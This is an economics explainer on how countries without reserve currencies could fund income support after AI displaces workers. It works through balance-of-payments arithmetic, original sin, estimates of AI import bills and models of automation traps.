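# Fiscal room for income support after AI displacement in economies without reserve currencies

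## What limits a government that cannot pay for imports in its own money?

Fiscal room is how much more a government can spend without losing access to finance or setting off an inflation or currency crisis. It becomes pressing if artificial intelligence (AI) takes over a large part of paid work, because governments may then want to provide income support (cash for people who have lost earnings or are poor) or demand support (spending or tax cuts that keep total spending in the economy from falling). The United States can pay in dollars for both such a programme and whatever the recipients buy from abroad. Kenya, Pakistan and the Philippines can hand out shillings, rupees and pesos, but few foreign suppliers accept those currencies. Most such countries also import their AI, so replacing workers with it adds to their import bill.

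### Budget, capacity and foreign exchange

Public spending faces three limits, and a government can reach any one of them well before the other two. The most familiar is the budget. A government covers its spending with taxes or borrowing, and lenders ask for higher interest or stop lending once they doubt that future taxes will repay them. A government with its own central bank can also have the bank create money, though economists dispute how much lasting support that can pay for.

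Domestic capacity also limits spending. When spending outruns the workers, land, buildings, machines and electricity available to produce what people want to buy, prices rise. Mass displacement would loosen this limit in one respect, since it leaves people idle. *Balance of payments constrained growth models* (Thirlwall, 2011) makes the standard Keynesian point that new money raises output before prices where resources are unemployed. For example, a laid-off clerk can in principle cook, build or look after children.

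A country without oil cannot produce diesel, however many idle clerks it has. Foreign sellers of fuel, medicines, machine parts and software want dollars or euros, and a country can pay them only with foreign currency it earns, borrows or draws from reserves. This limit is called the foreign-exchange constraint. Thirlwall, a British economist who has worked on it since the 1970s, calls foreign exchange "scarcer than saving in many contexts". The constraint is separate from a shortage of saving. Citizens may save enough pesos to buy every bond their government wants to sell, and the country may still lack the dollars to buy a turbine. Hollis Chenery put both shortages into a "dual-gap" model in 1960.

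### Where the foreign currency comes from

A country's balance of payments records all payments between its residents and the rest of the world. The table shows one for an imaginary country with a national income of $100 billion, whose currency, the peso, trades at ten to the dollar.

| Billions of dollars in a year | Coming in | Going out | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods and services | 25 | 32 | −7 |
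| Investment income (interest, profits) | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Remittances (money that migrants send home) | 6 | 1 | +5 |
| **Current account** | **32** | **36** | **−4** |
| Loans and investment from abroad, less repayments | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| Drawn from the central bank's reserves | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| **Total** | **38** | **38** | **0** |

The total is zero in every country and every year because each dollar paid out must come from somewhere. This country pays $4 billion more abroad than it earns there, and this shortfall is its external gap. Foreign lenders and investors cover $3 billion of it, and the central bank covers the other $1 billion from its foreign currency reserves. Those reserves can run out, and the lenders can stop lending abruptly.

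A current account deficit does not prove that a country is in trouble. Thirlwall notes that it matters whether the deficit is financed by foreign direct investment, which comes in independently of the deficit, or by loans arranged to cover it. Foreign loans to pay for income support would be the second kind, and they may require higher interest rates, which discourage investment at home.

How tightly the limit binds depends on the import propensity, the share of each extra unit of spending that goes on imports. Thirlwall goes back to a formula that Roy Harrod published in 1933. Let X stand for exports, M₀ for the imports that a country buys whatever its income, and m for the import propensity. If people spend all their income and the relative prices of exports and imports stay put, trade balances at an income of

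Y = (X − M₀) / m.

Suppose the imaginary country buys $7 billion of imports whatever its income, and spends a quarter of its income on further imports. At an income of $100 billion it imports 7 + 25 = $32 billion, as in the table. It earns $25 billion from exports and a net $3 billion from remittances and investment income, so it would need no foreign finance at an income of (25 + 3 − 7) / 0.25 = $84 billion. If it lost its $4 billion of foreign finance and prices did not change, its income would have to fall by $16 billion, or four dollars for each dollar of finance lost.

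The orthodox objection is that a floating exchange rate can close the trade gap without a slump. A shortage of dollars makes dollars more expensive, so imports cost more and exports look cheaper to foreigners. The gap then closes if buyers respond strongly enough to price, which means that the price elasticities of demand for exports and imports must add up to more than one (the Marshall–Lerner condition). Thirlwall doubts that this works well, because domestic prices tend to rise after a devaluation and erode the advantage, foreign competitors may cut their own prices, and demand for some countries' exports and imports barely responds to price in the short run. Thirlwall also points to the large imbalances that have survived forty years of floating rates, but this is weaker evidence, since they may have survived because lenders were happy to fund them. Even when a depreciation works, it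 does so partly by making imported food and fuel unaffordable for some people, and recipients of income support would be among them.

### Whose money do foreigners accept?

A reserve currency is one that foreigners widely hold and accept in payment. The usual measure is how much of it central banks hold. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in payments difficulties and collects the data, lists eight currencies separately and groups the rest together. Total reserves, excluding gold, were $13.22 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Dollar’s Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold* (2026). The dollar made up 56.7% of that, or about $7.5 trillion. A Russian newswire report on the same data, ПРАЙМ's *Доля евро в резервах мировых центробанков выросла до 20,6%* (2026), gives the euro 20.6%, the yen 5.0%, the pound 4.6%,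 the Canadian dollar 2.5% and the Australian dollar 2.3%. The Chinese renminbi had about 2.1% and the Swiss franc 0.3%. All other currencies, including the Korean won and the Kenyan shilling, made up the remaining 6% or so.

These shares change from quarter to quarter, sometimes without anyone buying or selling reserves. The IMF compiles the figures from voluntary, confidential reports by 149 economies and adds them up in dollars, so a weaker dollar lowers the dollar's share even if holdings don't change (Kwende, Nephew and Sánchez-Muñoz, 2025, *Dollar's Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter*). The euro's latest gain, however, came mainly from active purchases. *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) argues that shifts of half a percentage point get too much attention, since the world's stock of dollar reserves has hardly changed in ten years.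 A country outside the group of eight has little reason to expect to join it soon.

Reserve-currency status is a matter of degree, with the United States at one end of the scale. Its current-account deficit in 2025 was the largest of any country, at about 0.9% of world income. Allen, Caruso Bloeck and colleagues (2026), in the IMF's External Sector Report, put that at roughly the combined surpluses of China, the euro area and the oil exporters. The United States pays for its imports in money it issues, so it does not run out of dollars, though too much spending can still cause inflation. Euro-area members are harder to place on the scale. Greece, for example, pays for most of its imports in its own currency but cannot decide to create more of it.

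Some central banks can borrow dollars directly from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, through a swap line. The Fed exchanges dollars for the other central bank's currency, and the two reverse the trade later. The Fed has standing lines with the European Central Bank and the central banks of Britain, Canada, Japan and Switzerland. In March 2020 it opened temporary lines for nine more, including those of Brazil, Mexico and South Korea. Because of its swap line, Switzerland has no trouble getting dollars even though the franc makes up only 0.3% of world reserves, so reserve shares are a poor guide to the standing of countries like it. But the loans are short-term, and the US decides who can borrow. Swap lines can calm a financial panic, but they weren't designed to pay for several years of imports.

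Most large emerging economies, such as Brazil, Colombia and South Africa, let their currencies float. A dollar shortage there shows up first as a falling exchange rate and dearer imports. Saudi Arabia, Jordan and the African countries that use the CFA franc have a peg instead, meaning a promise to exchange local money for dollars or euros at a fixed price. Under a peg, extra local money that people spend on imports comes back to the central bank as a demand for its reserves, and the promise lasts as long as the reserves do. (Saudi Arabia has oil, which makes the promise much easier to keep.)

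Countries such as Ecuador, El Salvador and Panama are the extreme case because they use the US dollar at home. Their shops and foreign suppliers accept the same money, and depreciation cannot inflate their dollar debts. But their governments cannot issue dollars, so they must tax or borrow to fund all income support before paying it out. When dollars are short, the economy has to adjust through wages and employment rather than the exchange rate.

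### Original sin

A country's standing also determines which currency it can borrow in. In the late 1990s the economists Barry Eichengreen and Ricardo Hausmann used the term "original sin" for a country's inability to borrow abroad in its own currency. They wanted to explain why emerging economies get into trouble at debt levels that rich countries manage easily.

Suppose the imaginary country's government owes foreigners $30 billion at 6% interest and collects 180 billion pesos in taxes. At ten pesos to the dollar, the debt is worth 300 billion pesos, or 30% of national income, and the yearly interest of $1.8 billion costs 18 billion pesos, a tenth of tax revenue. If the peso then falls to fifteen to the dollar, the debt rises to 450 billion pesos without any new borrowing. That is 45% of the old national income, and the interest now costs 27 billion pesos. The extra 9 billion pesos would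 have paid half a million people 1,500 pesos a month for a year. If the debt had been in pesos, the depreciation would not have changed the amount owed. Inflation will later raise tax receipts and lower these ratios somewhat.

A currency usually falls when exports or foreign lending have already weakened. The import bill in local money therefore rises just as more people need help, and the higher bill can push the currency down further.

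In *Yet it Endures*, Eichengreen, Hausmann and Panizza (2022) examined how much had changed in a quarter of a century. Their simplest index is the share of a country's international bonds that are in foreign currencies. Across 85 developing and emerging economies from 1994 to 2021, the median was 100% throughout, and the average stayed between 95% and 99%. A second index allows for hedging. It counts bonds in a country's currency whoever issued them, because a World Bank bond in rand, for example, gives South Africa a possible partner for swapping currency risk. On that measure, the average fell to as low as 87% around 2007 to 2012, before rising again to 94%.

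Eichengreen and colleagues find that investors' distrust of governments with a history of inflation only partly explains "original sin", the inability to borrow abroad in one's own money. No country in their data combines high inflation with low original sin, but plenty have low inflation and still cannot borrow this way, so low inflation looks necessary but not sufficient. The size of the economy is the best predictor of the hedging-adjusted index of original sin, and the result holds without China and India. Small countries can do little about their size, though, and its effect is modest. By the paper's estimates, an economy ten times larger scores only about 0.06 to 0.12 lower.

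Their main indexes cover international bonds, so they miss one large change. Many governments now sell local-currency bonds on their home market, to both residents and foreigners. Chen, Ferrante and colleagues, in the IMF's Global Financial Stability Report of October 2025, studied government debt in 56 emerging and developing economies. In twelve major emerging markets, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico and the Philippines, more than two-thirds of government debt is in local currency. The other economies still rely significantly on foreign-currency debt, and the poorer ones often depend on external loans. *Overcoming original sin* (Onen, Shin and von Peter, 2025) likewise describes real but slow progress, greatest in the major emerging markets and greater for governments than for other borrowers.

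They give institutions a key role, while Eichengreen and colleagues stress size. But Eichengreen and colleagues also found less original sin where the rule of law was stronger when they used data on foreign-held government bonds, which cover only about twenty mostly larger economies. Institutions seem to help countries big enough to interest foreign investors, but there is much less sign that they help small and poor ones.

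Local-currency bonds also shift the currency risk to foreign investors without eliminating it. Foreigners who hold peso bonds lose money when the peso falls, so they have a strong incentive to sell early, a problem economists call "original sin redux". Chen and colleagues find that bond markets react more strongly to global shocks when foreigners hold more of the bonds, and less strongly when domestic investors, especially banks, hold more. Relying on domestic banks is also dangerous because if the government cannot pay, the banks fail too.

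A local bond market cannot supply foreign currency. A government that sells peso bonds to its own pension funds receives pesos, so the country still needs as much foreign currency as before to pay for its imports. Borrowing in pesos does help the government, because its debts no longer grow when the currency falls, and it may be enough to avoid the budget limit for a while.

A government with its own currency can always pay displaced workers in local money. The workers will spend some of it on things people at home can supply, such as housing, haircuts and vegetables from nearby farms. Some will also go to sellers abroad who want dollars, either directly, for goods such as phones and antibiotics, or indirectly, for the diesel that runs the buses and the fertiliser used to grow the vegetables. How much support the country can afford depends on whether it will have enough dollars once AI has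 changed its exports and imports.

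## What happens to the budget and the external accounts when imported AI replaces workers?

Imported AI can leave a country short of dollars in two ways. Local firms start paying foreign suppliers for AI, and foreign clients may stop paying local workers for jobs that AI can now do. One formula covers both:

sustainable resident income = (exports + remittances + net foreign finance − AI fees) / import propensity

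AI fees are payments to foreign suppliers for using AI models, including subscriptions, metered use and licences. Resident income is everything that people and firm owners in the country receive, including remittances and government support. The terms in brackets add up to the foreign currency left for ordinary imports after the country pays its AI fees. Dividing this sum by the import propensity gives the income at which people want to spend exactly that much on ordinary imports.

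This formula modifies Harrod's by adding remittances and foreign finance to exports and by replacing the imports that a country buys regardless of its income with AI fees. Bhering, Serrano and Freitas (2019) start from the same kind of multiplier, with a fixed real exchange rate, and derive a limit on the growth rate.

The formula uses Harrod's assumptions that people spend all their income and that prices and the exchange rate are fixed. It also assumes that AI does not raise output. None of these assumptions is quite true, but they make the arithmetic easier to follow.

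### Two ways to lose $5 billion of wages

Suppose a country has an income of $100 billion and spends 30% of it on imports (an import propensity of 0.3). It also earns $30 billion abroad, so it needs no foreign finance.

In case A, firms that sell to the home market, such as banks and accountants, replace workers who earned $5 billion a year. The firms pay foreign AI suppliers $1.5 billion and keep the other $3.5 billion as profit. To replace all the lost wages, the government can tax away the $3.5 billion of new profit, but it has to borrow the remaining $1.5 billion because that money has gone abroad. Income stays at $100 billion and people still buy $30 billion of imports. The AI fees are added to those imports, so the country has an external gap of $1.5 billion every year.

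If nobody abroad will lend, income falls to (30 − 1.5) / 0.3 = $95 billion. Residents are $1.5 billion poorer at first, and since they spend 70% of their income at home, local shops and landlords take in about $1 billion less. They then spend less too, and so on until income has fallen by $5 billion. At that point people buy $1.5 billion less in imports, which is enough to pay for the AI. The government can still tax the profit and give it to the workers, but this only changes who bears the loss.

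Income falls by as much as wages do here only because AI costs 30% of the wages it replaces and the import propensity is also 0.3. If AI cost 50% of those wages, income would fall by $8.3 billion.

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model an economy much like case A, in which two sectors that sell only at home buy AI from abroad. Displaced workers crowd into other jobs, where wages fall, while the AI fees leave the country. They describe a possible "double harm" in which cheap AI first cuts these workers' real wages and a later rise in its price hurts them again.

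In case B, the lost $5 billion of wages came from outsourcing exports, which are services such as call-centre work and software development sold to clients abroad. The foreign client buys the AI, so the workers' country pays no AI fees. But the country loses $5 billion of foreign earnings, and the client keeps the savings abroad, where the workers' government cannot tax them. To replace the wages in full, the government has to borrow all $5 billion abroad. Without that finance, income falls to 25 / 0.3 = $83.3 billion, a drop of more than three dollars for each dollar of lost wages.

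| Billions of dollars in a year | Foreign earnings | AI fees | Other imports | External gap | Resident income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Case A, wages fully replaced | 30 | 1.5 | 30 | 1.5 | 100 |
| Case A, no foreign finance | 30 | 1.5 | 28.5 | 0 | 95 |
| Case B, wages fully replaced | 25 | 0 | 30 | 5 | 100 |
| Case B, no foreign finance | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 83.3 |

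Lost remittances work like case B. If migrants lose their jobs to AI and send home $5 billion less, their home country loses $5 billion of foreign currency and gains no new profit to tax. This can happen even in countries where AI threatens few local jobs. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) finds that counting AI exposure in the countries where migrants work raises measured exposure for 18 of the 19 home countries with remittances above 10% of national income.

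Foreign ownership can make case A as costly as case B. If foreigners own the banks and accounting firms and take the $3.5 billion of profit home as dividends, the country pays out $5 billion more than before. Without foreign finance, its income again falls to $83.3 billion, unless the government can tax the profit before it leaves.

### Saving, prices and the exchange rate

If the owners in case A save their $3.5 billion in a local bank, the government can borrow it in pesos and pay the workers without raising taxes. The external gap is still $1.5 billion. If the owners buy foreign shares with it instead, the gap grows to $5 billion.

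Prices may also fall, because competition can force firms to pass their savings on to customers. This leaves less profit to tax but increases what everyone's money can buy. If the firms in case A passed on the whole $3.5 billion, the cost of living would fall by about 3.5%. An income of $95 billion would then buy roughly what $98.4 billion bought before, provided that people still spent 30% of their income on imports. *Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models a small open economy that pays for foreign AI agents and finds that cheaper local services can raise total consumption even while income falls. How much cheaper services help depends on how much of the saving the foreign supplier keeps.

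Depreciation gives workers limited relief from competition with imported AI. A weaker peso makes foreign AI more expensive in pesos, but if AI costs 30% of the wages it replaces, a dollar would have to cost 3.3 times as many pesos before local workers were cheaper, even if their wages did not rise. The peso would have to fall just as far before a foreign client found a local call centre cheaper than AI. Any help from depreciation therefore has to come from the country's other exports and imports.

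### When AI raises output or exports

The most important assumption is that AI does not raise output. In case A, a 5% increase in exports, or $1.5 billion, would be enough to pay for the country's AI and bring income back to $100 billion. Each further dollar of exports supports another $3.30 of income. Extra output for the home market helps in this way only if it replaces imports. A local software firm saves dollars when it takes business from a foreign one, but a bank earns none by answering its customers faster.

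Levy Yeyati's model makes this distinction between exporters and local services. When local services hand tasks to foreign AI, more of what people spend at home ends up abroad, and no new foreign currency comes in. Exporters also pay for AI, but it lowers their costs, so they can produce and sell more. With balanced trade, income equals

(1 − exporters' AI share) × tradable output / (tradables' share of spending + local services' share of spending × their AI share),

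where "AI share" means the part of a sector's revenue that goes to foreign AI suppliers. The formula differs from the one above in that fees rise and fall with sales. In case A this makes little difference: income would settle at $95.2 billion rather than $95 billion.

Levy Yeyati takes spending and income shares from the 2014 national accounts of Brazil and Mexico. If AI took over half the tasks in Brazil's local services and none in its tradable sector, the formula implies that tradable output would have to grow by 24% to keep income from falling. If AI took over half the tasks in both sectors, the figure would be 75%. For Mexico, it would be 35%. If tradable output did not grow, the first Brazilian scenario would lower income by 19%, and restoring it would take foreign finance equal to almost 9% of the original income every year. Part of that money would pay for more AI, since local firms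 buy more of it when their sales recover.

These numbers are much worse than in case A, largely because firms in the model spend the same share of revenue on a task whether a worker or AI does it. If AI costs a third as much as a worker, they buy three times as much of it, so all the money that used to pay the worker goes abroad, compared with only 30% in case A. Levy Yeyati also tries versions in which the share can change, and AI in local services still lowers income in all of them, though by different amounts.

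The losses also depend on a wage floor, below which people stop taking paid work. If wages are still above it, displaced workers find other jobs at lower pay, and AI that saves costs raises the country's total output. Once wages reach the floor, AI in local services lowers income unless exports make up for it. It also lowers output, measured at constant prices, if the foreign supplier keeps more than about 15% of the saving in Brazil or 17% in Mexico, however cheap the AI is to run. For exporters, the thresholds are about 66% and 45%. Nobody has measured the shares that suppliers actually keep, but if the AI in case A costs its supplier $0.5 billion to run, it saves $4.5 billion in total. The supplier's $1 billion margin would then be 22% of the saving, above both countries' thresholds for local services but below those for exporters.

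Export prices can also change, for instance if AI lowers the world price of the services a country sells. In the Brazilian version of the model, a 1% fall in export prices lowers income by 2.4% once wages have reached the floor.

Cheaper AI can also improve the trade balance. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) simulates a 1% fall in the price of imported AI in a typical Latin American economy. Where AI replaces workers, firms use more of it but spend less on it in total because each unit costs less. The country then pays down some of its foreign debt, and its borrowing costs fall. The trade balance also improves where AI makes workers more productive instead of replacing them.

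This conflicts with Levy Yeyati's result less than it seems to. Montes-Rojas and colleagues model a fall in the price of AI that firms already use, while Levy Yeyati models a shift of new tasks from people to AI. The Latin American model also assumes that displaced workers move straight into informal jobs at the same wage, so none become unemployed. In the coming years, AI will probably both become cheaper and take on more tasks, and the models do not show which change will affect the import bill more.

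A fall in income also makes existing support harder to pay for. If a consumption tax funds a grant to every resident that costs $10 billion a year, the tax rate is 10% when income is $100 billion. It has to rise to 12% if income falls to $83.3 billion, as in case B. A scheme that pays only people without work would also have to support more claimants. If its cost rose from $10 billion to $15 billion, the tax rate would be 18% at the lower income. Levy Yeyati derives both effects, assuming that the support itself does not make people less willing to work.

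Foreign currency reserves could cover the gap for a while, but firms have no reason to consider the cost of using them up when they decide to replace workers with AI.

### How lost wages become other firms' lost sales

In the two cases above, the number of jobs lost was fixed from the start. But workers who lose their wages stop buying from other local firms, and weak sales may push those firms to automate too.

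*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) studies this question with a model of service firms, such as law offices and design studios, that all already use generative AI. Each firm either keeps a full team of specialists to work with the AI or replaces part of the team with it. A full team costs the same whether business is good or bad, while AI fees depend on the number of client jobs. But a full team does better work, so the firm keeps more of each dollar it earns.

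Suppose a team costs $200,000 a year and lets a firm keep an extra 20 cents of each dollar of sales. The team pays for itself if sales are above $1 million. If all firms keep their teams, the teams' local spending brings each firm's sales to $1.05 million, so keeping a team is worthwhile. If all firms replace their teams, sales are only $950,000, and a firm that rebuilt its team alone would lose money. Both situations are stable, but every firm earns more when all keep their teams. Firms' expectations can determine which situation occurs, since a firm that thinks others are about to automate also expects its own sales to fall.

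The trap can arise only when a team's cost is fairly close to what it brings in. In this example, both outcomes are stable only if each firm sells between $900,000 and $1 million to clients outside the area. Every firm keeps its team if sales are above that range and automates if they are below it.

Local ownership keeps profits in the area, but AI fees still leave, and Banerjee and Wang find that local ownership makes the trap more likely under some conditions. Rearranging their equation for the area's external balance gives the formula at the start of this section, with dividends to outside owners also subtracted.

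Under the proposed remedy, firms that have automated pay into a pool that goes to firms that have kept their teams. The payments add up to zero, so the scheme needs neither taxes nor foreign currency, and it ends by itself once every firm has a team again. California and China already have similar schemes for carmakers, in which those that sell too few electric vehicles buy credits from those that sell more. Chinese carmakers paid each other 10.9 billion yuan for such credits in 2021. For AI, a regulator would have to work out which firms had replaced people, which is harder than counting cars. Firms would also have to believe that others were going to rebuild their teams. If few teams are left, rebuilding them may cost more than it is worth.

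A footnote in the paper considers outside money, such as a central government grant. Residents spend part of it on local services, so every firm's market grows, though AI fees and dividends to outside owners grow too. In the example, if residents spend half their income locally, an outside transfer of more than $100,000 per firm would lift sales above $1 million even if all the firms had automated. Firms would then profit from rebuilding their teams, and once they all had, the transfer could stop. Taxing some residents to pay others would not have this effect, because in the model they all spend the same share of their income locally.

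Banerjee and Wang model a region, such as a city, that shares its currency and interest rate with the rest of a country, so it has no exchange rate that can fall and no central bank that can run out of reserves. The nearest national equivalents are countries that use the dollar, such as Ecuador and Panama. In a country with its own currency, a depreciation would reduce wages in dollar terms. This might weaken the trap, since Banerjee and Wang find that more flexible wages make it less likely.

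*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a related model in which extra demand saves no jobs. A firm that replaces a worker gets the whole saving, but the worker's lost spending hurts every firm in the sector. A firm with six equal rivals bears only a seventh of the lost sales. Each firm therefore automates more than is best for the firms as a group, whatever the others do. In one example, AI costs 30% of a wage, workers spend half their income in the sector, and displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay. With very many firms, the sector then automates at twice the rate that would maximise the firms' joint profits.

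A basic income does not change firms' incentive to replace workers. It adds the same amount to demand however many workers a firm replaces, so profits rise but the gain from replacing the next worker stays the same. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that support paid only to displaced workers makes each layoff less damaging to demand, which brings actual automation closer to the level that is best for all the firms. This does not save jobs, because by the model's formula firms automate slightly more when their laid-off workers can still afford to buy from them. They favour a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that rival firms lose. In a country that imports AI, such a tax would also lower the bill for AI fees.

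The two models give different results for extra demand because they treat labour costs differently. In Banerjee and Wang's model, teams are an overhead that a firm can afford only when it is busy. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, replacing a worker saves the same amount whether business is good or bad. Banerjee and Wang's model probably fits a law firm's specialists better, while *The AI Layoff Trap* probably fits call-centre staff better. *The AI Layoff Trap* also has no foreign trade, so its result about basic income covers only what firms would do, not whether a country could pay for the imports that recipients buy.

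### The IMF's scenario exercise

In December 2025 the IMF asked about 30 of its staff and 15 outside experts to consider how very capable AI would affect the world economy. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The participants discussed two scenarios in which AI matches human experts within five years. In the "baseline" scenario, regulation, public resistance and poor infrastructure slow its spread, while in the "runaway" scenario it faces few obstacles. Small groups first discussed what would happen if policies stayed the same, and then how governments might respond.

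They expected wage taxes to raise less as employment and pay fell. Higher taxes on companies would make up only part of the loss, because capital can move abroad. They thought this would be worst in the runaway scenario and in countries that mainly buy AI services rather than produce them. Social spending would have to rise at the same time, and benefits that depend on past formal employment would protect fewer people. The report recommends taxing capital income and unusually high profits more effectively but advises against blunt "robot taxes", which puts it somewhat at odds with Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas.

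The participants also expected foreign earnings to fall. As robots reduce the advantage of cheap labour, manufacturing would return to rich countries, and services would gather in a few digital hubs. Capital would leave countries that lack reliable electricity, clear rules and good access to data, and go to countries that have them. Migration from poorer to richer countries would probably decline as rich countries needed fewer workers, which would eventually reduce remittances. The effect on migration was less clear in the baseline scenario, because displaced workers might move to countries where AI had not yet taken over their kind of work. In both scenarios, AI would still add some growth in emerging and low-income countries, but less than in rich countries.

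These are expert opinions, not model results, and Barhoumi and colleagues do not quantify the losses. The ten participating institutions included the US Federal Reserve, Google DeepMind and several American universities, but no government or university from a developing country. The exercise is still useful because it considers several changes at once, almost all of which would hurt a country that imports its AI. In the example above, suppose that exports fall by $2 billion, migrants send home $1 billion less, investors take out $1 billion and AI fees come to $1.5 billion. None of these is very large for an economy of $100 billion, but together they would reduce the income it can sustain to (30 − 5.5) / 0.3 = $81.7 billion.

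## How large is the bill for imported AI, and can it be reduced?

Official statistics do not list AI fees separately, so economists have to estimate them. Quach and Huang (2026) do this for East and Southeast Asia in *AI-as-a-Service*. Both work at the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), which monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and Korea.

The higher estimate of a country's yearly ChatGPT imports is its share of visits to ChatGPT's website in the first half of 2026 multiplied by the revenue of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which was running at about $25 billion a year in February 2026. The Philippines accounted for 2.33% of visits, which gives $583 million. The lower estimate, $350 million, counts only consumer subscriptions, which bring in roughly 60% of OpenAI's revenue. For the whole region except China, the higher estimate is $4.1 billion, or about 0.7% of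 the region's imports of digitally delivered services, which range from software and cloud computing to consulting and licences.

| | Payments to OpenAI, millions of dollars a year | Share of digitally delivered services imports | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 494–823 | 1.6–2.7% | 0.03–0.06% |
| Philippines | 350–583 | 2.4–4.0% | 0.07–0.12% |
| Vietnam | 318–530 | – | 0.06–0.11% |
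| Malaysia | 129–215 | 0.5–0.8% | 0.03–0.05% |
| Thailand | 101–168 | 0.3–0.5% | 0.02–0.03% |
| Cambodia | 12–20 | 1.8–3.0% | 0.02–0.04% |

The last column uses each country's approximate GDP in 2025. Vietnam's share of services imports is missing because sources disagree about how much it imports.

The method assumes that a visit from Manila earns OpenAI as much as one from New York. The Manila visit probably earns less, since fewer Filipinos pay for a subscription, so the figures for poorer countries may be too high. But the figures also leave out every other supplier. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of about $47 billion a year in May 2026. If the Philippines also accounted for 2.33% of that, it would pay Anthropic another $1.1 billion, and the two bills together would come to about 0.34% of GDP. The true figure is likely to be lower, because Anthropic sells mostly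 to businesses, many of them in rich countries.

Either way, the bill is still small. In case A above, where AI replaced workers who earned 5% of national income, AI fees came to 1.5% of national income. For the Philippines, that would be more than $7 billion a year, or about half of what it now spends on imports of digitally delivered services.

Quach and Huang also cite *Through the looking glass* (Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues, 2025), in which economists at the World Trade Organization (WTO) simulate the effects of AI on world trade over 15 years. The paper estimates that imports could meet up to 78% of AI demand in net-importing countries. If 78% of the AI spending in case A went abroad, the country would need $1.2 billion of foreign currency for it instead of $1.5 billion.

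Importing most of its AI need not make a country poorer. The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025*, which uses a similar simulation, projects that by 2040 AI would raise incomes by 11% in middle-income countries and 8% in low-income ones, even if their digital infrastructure does not catch up. But in that simulation AI takes over only about 3% of the tasks of low-skilled workers and 7 to 9% of the tasks of everyone else. The WTO adds that if AI services grew faster than it assumes, employment and real wages would fall for medium- and high-skilled workers. The projected gains are therefore a weak guide to what would happen under mass displacement.

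### Why the payments are hard to see

Many companies buy AI as part of a larger cloud contract, and the invoice may not show what the AI cost. A chatbot subscription on a personal credit card is hard to pick out among millions of small foreign purchases. Suppliers also bill through subsidiaries in other countries, so a bank in Manila that pays an American supplier's Singapore office appears to be importing from Singapore.

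Some payments do not cross a border at first. Quach and Huang give the example of a Singaporean firm that pays the local subsidiary of Amazon's cloud business in Singapore dollars. The balance of payments does not record this purchase. The subsidiary may later send money abroad as profit or to pay for computing capacity, licences or equipment, and statisticians record each of these under a different heading.

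Most of the money therefore probably appears in the current account, but is not identified as spending on AI. A central bank that sees imports of computer services rise cannot tell how much of the rise is due to AI, or whether the firms that bought the AI are exporting more as a result. Quach and Huang suggest combining trade statistics with payment records, tax data, business surveys and figures from the suppliers.

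### Is AI India's next oil bill?

In India, several business leaders and commentators compare AI fees to the cost of imported oil. Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the software company Zoho, has called them an "oil import bill" for the AI era (Inc42, 2026). The Pioneer's *AI's hidden cost for India* makes the case in more detail. India has long paid for its deficit in goods by exporting services and receiving remittances. Firms and government departments now pay for AI every month, often in foreign currency, and each new use makes it harder to give up. Foreign investment can hide the growing bill for years. AI also lowers the price that Indian firms can charge abroad for work such as code review and customer support.

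The article gives no amounts, and the figures available so far are small. Vembu told Inc42 that Zoho, which has sales of more than a billion dollars a year, spends "a few million a year" on AI subscriptions. Even if Indians accounted for a tenth of OpenAI's revenue, they would pay it $2.5 billion a year. India imported $775 billion of goods in the financial year 2025–26, according to The India Forum's *India's External Sector Woes*, and in a normal year it spends roughly $130 billion on crude oil. The payments to OpenAI would be about 2% of the oil bill.

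The comparison with oil fits hardware better. *From Oil to AI* (Agarwal, 2026) uses customs codes that the Federal Reserve chose as a rough measure of AI equipment. India's imports under these codes stayed between $150 million and $500 million a month for almost two decades, then passed $2 billion in April 2026. A full year at that rate would cost $24 billion, nearly a fifth of the oil bill. The codes include some equipment unrelated to AI and miss some that is related, and April may have been an unusual month.

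Foreign investors also supply the foreign currency for much of this equipment. When Microsoft builds a data centre in India, it brings in the dollars that pay for the chips, so the import does not draw on India's reserves. India pays later, when Microsoft sends the data centre's profits abroad. An Indian company that builds a data centre has to find the dollars at the start.

AI also differs from oil in that a government cannot stockpile access to a model that runs on someone else's computers. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and access did not return until 1 July. Foreign customers with prepaid credits would still have lost access. For now, most firms could manage without AI for a few weeks, or switch to another supplier, more easily than they could manage without diesel, but that will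 change if they dismiss the people who used to do the work.

### Falling prices and rising use

A country's AI bill is the price per unit of use times the number of units used. The price has fallen fast. Quach and Huang report that the cost of a given level of capability has dropped by more than 90%, and they cite an estimate that quality-adjusted prices fell by about 80% in two years.

Spending on AI has risen even as prices have fallen. OpenAI's yearly revenue went from about $3.4 billion in June 2024 to $25 billion in February 2026, a sevenfold increase in twenty months. If its quality-adjusted prices fell at the rate just given, its customers must have bought nearly thirty times as much. The simulation by Montes-Rojas and colleagues, in which firms spend less on AI when it gets cheaper, does not match this record. The simulation may fit better once most firms use AI and few new tasks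 remain for AI to take over.

Part of the increase comes from AI agents, which work through long tasks and use far more computing than a chat. Uber spent its 2026 budget for AI coding assistants within four months and then capped what each employee could spend, according to the Indian magazine Shaastra. A country cannot cap spending as easily, because thousands of firms each decide how much to spend.

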